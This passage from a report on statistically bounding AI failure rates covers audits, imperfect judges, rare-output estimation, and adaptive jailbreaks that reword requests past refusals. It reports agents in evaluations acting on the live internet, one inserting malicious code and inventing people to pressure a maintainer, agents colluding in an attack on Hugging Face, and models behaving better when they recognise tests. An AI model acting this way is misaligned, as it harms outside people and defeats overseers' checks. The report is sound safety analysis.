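Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 real responses, and that there were at most ten new kinds. For 95% confidence that none escaped, each must have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires about 20 expected appearances, so the smallest rate they could rule out was

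20/700,000 = 0.00286%,

or about 1 in 35,000. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's conversations. A kind just below that rate would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion responses.

The assumption that the audit catches everything that occurs ten times has little support. As evidence, the researchers report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common. For a known kind of failure and a perfect grader, 700,000 clean responses would support a tighter upper limit of about 4 in a million. Rarer failures will usually not appear. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

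### Why a good forecast is not an upper bound

A good forecast can be close to the true failure rate and still be too low, whereas a 95% upper confidence bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were below the true rate.

Adding a margin for sampling error to the calculator hacking forecast would not have been enough. The forecast corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 simulated responses, for which the Poisson formula gives an upper bound of 3.9 per 100,000. That bound would have been correct for the simulation, but the real rate in ChatGPT was nine times higher.

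A developer could instead multiply every forecast by a factor based on past errors, as in conformal calibration. If the next error were equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors for GPT-5.4, a forecast multiplied by 21 would be too low about 5% of the time. But 20 errors from one release are a weak basis for such a factor, because they can share a cause, such as a badly simulated tool, and the next model may come with new tools.

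The forecasts also apply only to the conversations that the researchers sampled. The sample excludes business customers, software that calls the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results show how a model behaves in use only if it acts the same way in both settings. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in use, and the bound on its failure rate would then be too low, no matter how many tests it passed.

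Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 distinguishes tests from real use. In one measurement, a separate copy of the model read whole transcripts and classified each as one or the other. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the tests were identifiable by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

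That shows what the model can tell when somebody asks. To see whether it considered the matter unprompted, monitors read the reasoning it wrote before answering:

| Share of transcripts | Tests for scheming or cheating | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that it is being tested | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about how it is being overseen | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover two groups of tests. In simulated deployment, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations, which is the method's clearest advantage over standard tests.

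Agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, are harder to place in a realistic setting. The researchers used a language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge then had to pick the real version of each session over the simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the simulator was given the original session, the code and records of past tool results. But GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, and another model might detect differences that it misses.

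A bound can be much weaker if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot recognises 99% of tests and never fails those. If it passes 30,000 tests, only about 300 provide any evidence, so the results support a limit of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The share of tests a model recognises is also uncertain, because it may recognise a test without its output showing this.

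A model could also behave worse if it mistakes real use for a test. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, investigators cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

### When the judge makes mistakes

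Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The share of all responses that it flags is then

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If the judge raises no false alarms, *m* equals *sp*, and zero flags in *n* responses give a bound of 3/(*sn*), as with any imperfect checker. For a judge that catches 80% of failures, the bound is 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*, so the pharmacy would need 3.75 million unflagged responses instead of 3 million to support a limit of one in a million.

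The 80% is usually an estimate too. Suppose the judge caught 80 of 100 known failures. If the assessor splits the 5% risk of a misleading result equally between the judge and the chatbot, *s* could be as low as 71%, and the bound becomes 5.2/*n*. Even with this correction, a judge that catches most overdoses of common painkillers may miss a dangerous combination of two rarer drugs.

False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose the chatbot fails on one response in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000. In a million responses, the judge flags about 8 of the 10 real failures and about 1,000 safe responses. The number of false alarms varies by about 32 from one sample to another, which hides the 8 failures. The assessor could subtract the expected number of false alarms, but would have to know the false-alarm rate *f* to within about 1% of its true value. That would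 take roughly 16 million correctly labelled safe responses.

Counting every flag as a failure is still valid, because *m* is never less than *sp*, but the resulting bound is about 1.3 in 1,000, or 130 times the true rate. If people check the 1,008 flagged replies and confirm the 8 real failures, the bound falls to 1.8 in 100,000. The assessor still has to divide by *s*, because these checks cannot find failures that the judge missed.

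A successful forecast does little to rule out this kind of error. Williams and colleagues used the same grader to make the forecasts and to measure the rates they were checked against. If the grader missed half of the fabricated facts in both, the forecast could match the measured rate while the true rate was twice as high. The researchers had validated their graders earlier, but they warn that detecting deception often depends on reading a model's reasoning, which may be harder with future models.

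### Estimating rarer outputs from inside the model

Plain sampling rarely finds a failure that occurs once in 100 million responses. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether they could estimate such a probability from a model's internal calculations, without any example of the failure. They estimated how often a random input would make a small model output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next.

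Their main internal method starts with the activations, the list of numbers from which the model calculates a score for each possible token. The researchers record these for many random inputs, split each list into two uncorrelated parts, and combine every first part with every second part. About 65,000 inputs yield 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

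Wu and Hilton compared this with importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. They used models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. They estimated the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in that many runs, so these estimates are rough for the rarest tokens.

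The argument for internal methods is that a search for inputs that cause a failure can find none, even when such inputs exist. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a given output would be practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the scrambled input as random.

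A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), reports weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no example and gave an estimate of zero, while the internal method tended to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted their estimates using the known true probabilities, which a real assessor would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older internal method could score better because it tended to overestimate. That tendency is useful to a safety assessor, but it does not make every estimate an upper bound.

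Harmful replies usually consist of many tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often whole replies are harmful by altering a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sampling from that version, and reweighting the results. This takes fewer samples than testing the original model, but the estimate can be far too low if the original fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

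### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues estimate risk from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. Each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful reply, even if the model nearly always refuses. A larger deployment will include more dangerous prompts, and the researchers found that the highest probability grows in a regular way. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Then

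−ln(−ln *Q*(*n*))

rises roughly in a straight line with ln *n*. They fit the line to the ten worst prompts in the test and extend it.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million (10^6) tries and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the method assumes that it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem even if no prompt succeeded during testing.

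The researchers tried this on several Claude models, using automatically written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by far more than that. Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

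The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is better than the 72% for a curve fitted to all the prompts but far above the 5% that a 95% bound allows. Jones and colleagues give no margin of error for individual forecasts and acknowledge that ten prompts may not represent the extremes. Like extrapolation from near misses, the method cannot account for kinds of prompts missing from the sample. The researchers also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt their prompts to what the model does.

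### Certificates for language models

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, object that the methods of Wu and Hilton and of Jones and colleagues give estimates without guarantees. They aim for a guaranteed range for the failure rate, but only for replies to one fixed prompt. The upper end is the exact binomial bound. For the lower end, they search possible replies token by token, favouring those likely to turn harmful, and add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. They can calculate these probabilities exactly because a language model assigns a probability to every token, and the total cannot exceed the true failure rate.

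In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. At one setting, the lower bound on the failure rate was about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper bound was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times higher. The upper bound was high because the researchers allowed each method only 1,000 tokens, enough for fewer than 100 replies. If they generated 100,000 replies and found no failures, the upper bound would fall to about 4 in 100,000.

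A lower bound can prove that a model misses a safety threshold, but not that it meets one. If the maximum allowed failure rate for that prompt were one in 10 million, this model would certainly exceed it, provided that the judge was right. The judge only looked for three chemical names, so it could count a reply as harmful even if the instructions were wrong. Nazeri and colleagues bound the rate for one prompt and leave distributions of prompts to future work.

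### Certificates for agents

An agent's failure may depend on hundreds of steps and several tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) bounds the probability that an agent breaks a rule by using the failure rates of its tools. An engineer tests each tool, such as a program that removes personal details from documents, on examples with known answers and calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound on its failure rate. The method then finds the highest probability that the agent breaks the rule, given those bounds and an assumption about whether the tools' failures are correlated. It also assumes that tools fail independently of anything an attacker does. This assumption is false if an attacker knows that the program overlooks names written backwards, because the attacker can then make it fail every time, whatever its average failure rate.

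As with redundant programs, several checks add little protection if they all fail together, which can happen when the same language model performs them. *Position* (2026) warns of such shared failures and adds that engineers must estimate all the rates again after changing the model. The binomial formula allows for random variation between runs, so it still works if every run starts afresh with the same model and settings. It fails when runs share memory, accounts or other conditions that one run can change for the next. *Position* therefore goes too far in arguing that the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed tests is untenable for agents because the same instruction can lead to different plans.

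For dangerous capabilities, the assessor wants to show that an agent will probably not complete a task, such as breaking into a network, within a given number of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates for this claim and warns against treating them as unconditional safety claims, because they depend on modelling assumptions that audits do not test. Changing those assumptions can substantially change the number of attempts a certificate covers.

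For example, suppose a task has five steps and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each one. If every attempt starts from the beginning, the agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt and about a 0.1% chance over 100 attempts. If it can save its progress and resume at the step where it failed, it has about a 98% chance of finishing within 100 attempts.

### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

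AISI's August 2026 report gives counts that can be used as a worked example. AISI asked agents running on seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated computer networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm.

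Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. If the runs were independent, the Clopper-Pearson bounds at 95% confidence would be:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
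| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 13.5% |

The 13.5% applies only to this mixture of models. With Mythos 5 alone, the same evaluation would probably have had a much higher rate.

It also applies only to these test conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access, and the filters that normally block cyberattacks were switched off. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope, although some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower because the filters are on, or higher for some tasks that the evaluation did not include. The runs were not sampled from the tasks that customers give to agents, so the binomial formula does not bound the rate in ordinary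 use.

The count could also be too low. AISI learned of the problem from a general security alert about unusual network traffic, then searched all the runs with automated scans and expert review. If that search found only 80% of the affected runs, the overall bound would rise to about 17%.

Even if none of the 122 runs had included an unsanctioned action, the upper bound on the failure rate would still have been 2.4%, or 24,000 failures per million runs.

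Even the 13.5% figure is not strictly valid, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and gave instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The 122 runs therefore provide less evidence than 122 independent tests would, and how much less cannot be calculated from the counts alone.

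## Which harms can a low average failure rate hide?

The van's limit of one failure in 10,000 demands is an average over the people it meets, the kinds of failure and the vans in the fleet. A fleet can stay within this limit and still endanger one group of people, cause a rare disaster or fail all at once. The average is also calculated as if nobody were trying to make the van fail.

### Harm that falls on a few people

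Suppose the van's camera is bad at recognising wheelchair users, who account for one demand in 200. The van fails on 1 in 100 of those demands and on 1 in 100,000 of the rest. The fleet of 1,000 vans meets a million demands a year, so it has about 60 failures a year, below its limit of 100. About 50 of the 60 involve wheelchair users. Their risk per demand is 100 times the limit and 1,000 times everybody else's.

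If a group accounts for a share *w* of demands, an overall limit of θ allows a failure rate of almost θ/*w* within that group. For wheelchair users, that is 2%. For a group that accounts for one demand in 20,000, the van could fail every time, and those failures would add up to only half the overall limit.

The risk budget that Levy and Perl propose has the same property, and they state that their certificate does not address fairness. The high allowance for a scratched lens is easy to defend, since anyone might meet a van with one. But when the high allowance applies to wheelchair users, the same people face the higher risk at every encounter.

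An authority can instead set a limit for each group, but this takes much more data. Supporting the van's limit for wheelchair users alone takes 29,956 demands that involve them, all without a failure. The fleet would need six years of ordinary use to meet that many. Engineers could stage the encounters on a track, but they would then have to show that the staged encounters resemble real ones.

Twenty groups need about 600,000 tests in total, all without a failure. If the authority approves the van only when it passes in every group, each group can still be tested at 95% confidence, because a van that exceeds the allowed failure rate in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing in that group, and therefore at most a 5% chance of approval. But even a good van, with a tenth of the allowed failure rate in every group, has a 74% chance of passing in any one group and only about a 1 in 400 chance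 of passing in all 20. Allowing up to three failures per group raises its chance of approval to about 85%, but takes about 1.6 million tests, over 50 times as many as the overall limit needs.

A single average has the advantage of counting every injury equally and directing repairs to where most injuries happen. Here, engineers trying to lower it would start with the failures involving wheelchair users. The average protects smaller groups less well. If a group accounted for one demand in 100,000 and the van failed on half of its encounters with them, they would suffer five failures a year, but a maker who wanted only to lower the average would fix more common faults first.

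Setting a separate failure-rate limit for each group protects only the groups that someone has named. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being over 70 or wearing dark clothes, define 1,024 combinations, and many will be too rare to test.

Harm can also build up across separate systems that each have a tolerable error rate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a concern about "systemic exclusion", in which every employer rejects the same worker because they all use the same algorithm. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors were independent, all ten would reject about one qualified applicant in ten billion. If they all use the same model and get the same answer about each applicant, 10% of qualified applicants get no job anywhere. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an assessor would have to track applicants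 across employers to notice the difference.

### Failures of different severity

Two hypothetical fleets both fail on one demand in 10,000. In fleet A, every failure does $20,000 of damage to a parked car. In fleet B, one failure in 1,000 starts a fire that costs $20 million, and the rest do no damage.

Both fleets lose an average of $2 per demand, so measuring expected harm instead of the failure rate doesn't distinguish them. An authority that considers one fire worse than 1,000 damaged cars needs a measure of the worst outcomes.

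Value-at-risk is the lowest loss that at most a share ε of demands exceed, and it can also bound failure rates. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share ε of demands.

| Measure | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss per demand | $2 | $2 |
| Value-at-risk, ε = one in a million | $20,000 | $0 |
| CVaR, ε = 1 in 100 | $200 | $200 |
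| CVaR, ε = one in a million | $20,000 | $2 million |
| CVaR, ε = one in ten million | $20,000 | $20 million |

Fleet B looks safer by value-at-risk because its fires are rarer than one in a million demands. CVaR includes the fires but distinguishes the fleets only if ε is small enough. So the authority has to decide in advance how rare a disaster it wants to account for. He et al. name both measures as possible tools for proving a safety boundary, but work through only value-at-risk.

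Separate limits for each level of severity are easier to explain, and nobody has to decide how many damaged cars are as bad as a death. The FAA's guidance for aircraft uses such limits, allowing "major" failure conditions up to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, "hazardous" ones up to about 10⁻⁷ and "catastrophic" ones up to about 10⁻⁹. The drawback is that the most severe outcomes have the lowest limits, which are the hardest to support with tests.

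Weighting failures by severity does not avoid this problem. After *n* clean tests, a loss of size *L* could still have a probability of about 3/*n*, so the upper bound on the expected loss is 3*L*/*n*. If the possible loss is $20 million, it takes 30 million clean tests to show that the expected loss is at most $2 per demand. If nobody can put a maximum on *L*, no number of clean tests is enough, because an event too rare to appear in the tests could still cause a loss large enough to make up most of the average.

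Assessors also cannot wait until they have seen a few catastrophes. A one-in-a-billion-demands disaster would occur about once in 1,000 years of the fleet's operation, and seeing it would mean suffering the harm the limit is meant to prevent. To show at 95% confidence that an AI model causes disasters on the scale named in California's law less than once in ten years, a developer would need 30 years of use without one. The developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

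The best response is to study the steps that lead to a disaster and to limit how bad it can get. If a fire requires a battery to overheat and a cut-off switch to fail, engineers can test how often batteries overheat and how often the switch fails on a hot battery. These tests cover only the known routes to a fire, but a cap on the damage can cover unknown routes as well. He and colleagues call for "physical-level external safety", meaning constraints that stop a machine from taking certain actions whatever its AI model outputs. If a speed limiter and a smaller battery reduced the largest possible loss from $20 million to $200,000, the 30 million tests would fall to 300,000. Engineers would then have to analyse the design to show that the cap holds in every case, because the tests cannot show this.

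### Copies that fail together

At its limit, the fleet has 100 failures a year. These might happen one at a time, about two a week, or there might be none for ten years and then 1,000 in one day after a faulty update reaches every van. The average is the same, but a city's hospitals can treat two injured people a week much more easily than 1,000 in a day.

AI agents can also fail together by influencing one another. An extreme case occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with others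 for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that most of the activity came from a single internal model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

Whether an agent joined the attack depended on what the others were doing, so the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200 as evidence of how often such attacks begin. An assessor who treated the 1,200 agents as independent trials would calculate, at 95% confidence, that at most 61% of such agents join an attack. That figure predicts very little, because the next evaluation might produce no attack at all or one that nearly every agent joins. The participation rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The agents that took part made up over 90% of those already in contact, 58% of all those that communicated, and no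 more than a few per cent of all those launched.

METR does not estimate how often this would happen again, and its agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The counts are also approximate, because some records were missing and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the rest, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

Tests of single agents could not have predicted such an attack. Suppose they showed that one isolated agent in 1,000 attacks an outside target. If 1,200 agents acted independently, about one would attack on average, and the chance of ten or more attacking would be less than one in a million. But if one evaluation in 1,000 contains an event that leads every agent to attack, each agent's failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, and all 1,200 attack together when that event occurs.

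#### Models of common-cause failure

Engineers have long had to deal with shared failures in redundant equipment, such as the backup pumps of a nuclear plant. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each component's failures affects all the components at once and that the rest are independent. If two components each fail with probability *q*, then

P(both fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

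Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in 1,000. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same action only once in a million. With β at 10%, they both miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. A third monitor would hardly help, because β*q*, the rate of misses with a shared cause, would stay the same.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component, so it cannot represent a cause that disables two monitors out of four. The alpha-factor model can, because it estimates from past failures what share affected exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Both methods need records of past failures, which are plentiful for pumps but scarce for AI models that developers replace every few months. Without such records, engineers look for features that components share, such as their design, maintenance and surroundings, and copies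 of one AI model share almost all of them.

Using models from different suppliers helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a short entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification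 called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues also make the best case for redundancy. They let every trio of programs vote, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. But if the programs had failed independently, with the same individual failure counts, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

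The researchers also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 trios never failed. But 10,296 of these included at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that had no failures, so a faulty program could never win the vote. Voting removed all failures in only 22% of the other 7,000 trios.

An assessor can make a statistical claim about shared failures by counting each fleet or evaluation as one trial, just as correlated test cases count as one test. But there are few such trials, and thirty independent evaluations without a mass failure would support an upper bound no lower than about 10% per evaluation. Developers can do more by limiting how many copies one cause can affect, for example by releasing updates to a few vans at a time, or by preventing agents from communicating and verifying that the barrier works.

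### People who choose the inputs

An attacker looks for situations in which the system fails, however rare they are in ordinary use. Suppose one sticker design in a billion makes the van ignore a road sign when placed on it. An attacker who finds that design can use it every time. Three billion tests of random stickers without a failure would bound the failure rate for random stickers, but the attacker's success rate would remain unknown.

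Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificate for this reason. They treat failures as aviation does, as random events. He and colleagues exclude attacks on hardware and software, but they do include people who deliberately behave in dangerous ways around a machine. Their reasonable worst case amounts to an attack budget, a set *A* of things that an attacker may do. The requirement becomes

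E[*f*(*x*, *a*)] < θ for every attack *a* in *A*,

where the average is over weather, traffic and everything else that the attacker does not control.

For the van, the budget might allow a person to step into the road at up to 3 metres per second, at least 15 metres ahead. If engineers prove the bound, it holds for anyone who stays within those limits, however cleverly they time the step. It doesn't cover someone who steps out at 10 metres or points a laser at the camera. It also isn't an estimate of how many people will try to cause a crash. Laws are a weak basis for the budget, because such people may not obey them.

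The requirement is hard to check because it has to hold for the worst attack in the budget. If there were only 100 possible attacks, testers could check that each one produced no failures in 29,956 tests. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Only a proof could cover them all, and existing proof methods can't handle models of that size.

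Developers usually test a defence against a collection of known attacks and report how many succeed. Attacks adapted to the defence can succeed far more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. The original results could still have been accurate for the attacks tested.

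An attacker can get past a model's refusals by repeatedly rewording a harmful request. Levy and Perl cite a finding that minor changes in wording make leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting past a refusal, an attacker who tried 45 of them would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

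Uneven harm, unequal severity and shared failures mostly call for a different measure than the average failure rate. With enough independent trials, sampling can support limits by group or by severity, and limits on mass failures. Sampling can't support a claim about an attacker who adapts, because assessors have no fixed distribution to sample from. Catastrophes too rare to observe pose a similar problem in practice, because the distribution may exist but nobody can collect enough data from it. In both cases, the main evidence has to come from proof or from limits on what the system can do.

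Developers can still bound the failure rate if they can limit how often attackers reach the system. If attackers make at most a share *a* of requests and the failure rate for everyone else is at most *p*, the overall rate is at most *p* + *a*, even if every attack succeeds. If identity checks kept hostile requests below 1 in 100,000, attacks would add at most 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate. However, attackers disguise their requests, which makes their share hard to limit.

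An assessor can also sample attackers. Suppose 30 independent teams of hackers each spend a week trying to break the pharmacy's chatbot and none succeeds. At 95% confidence, at most about 10% of comparable teams would succeed in a week. This bound is valid for teams with a week to spend, but it gives little assurance about a public service. If 100 such teams attacked the chatbot and each had a 10% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and it could publish its method for others to use.
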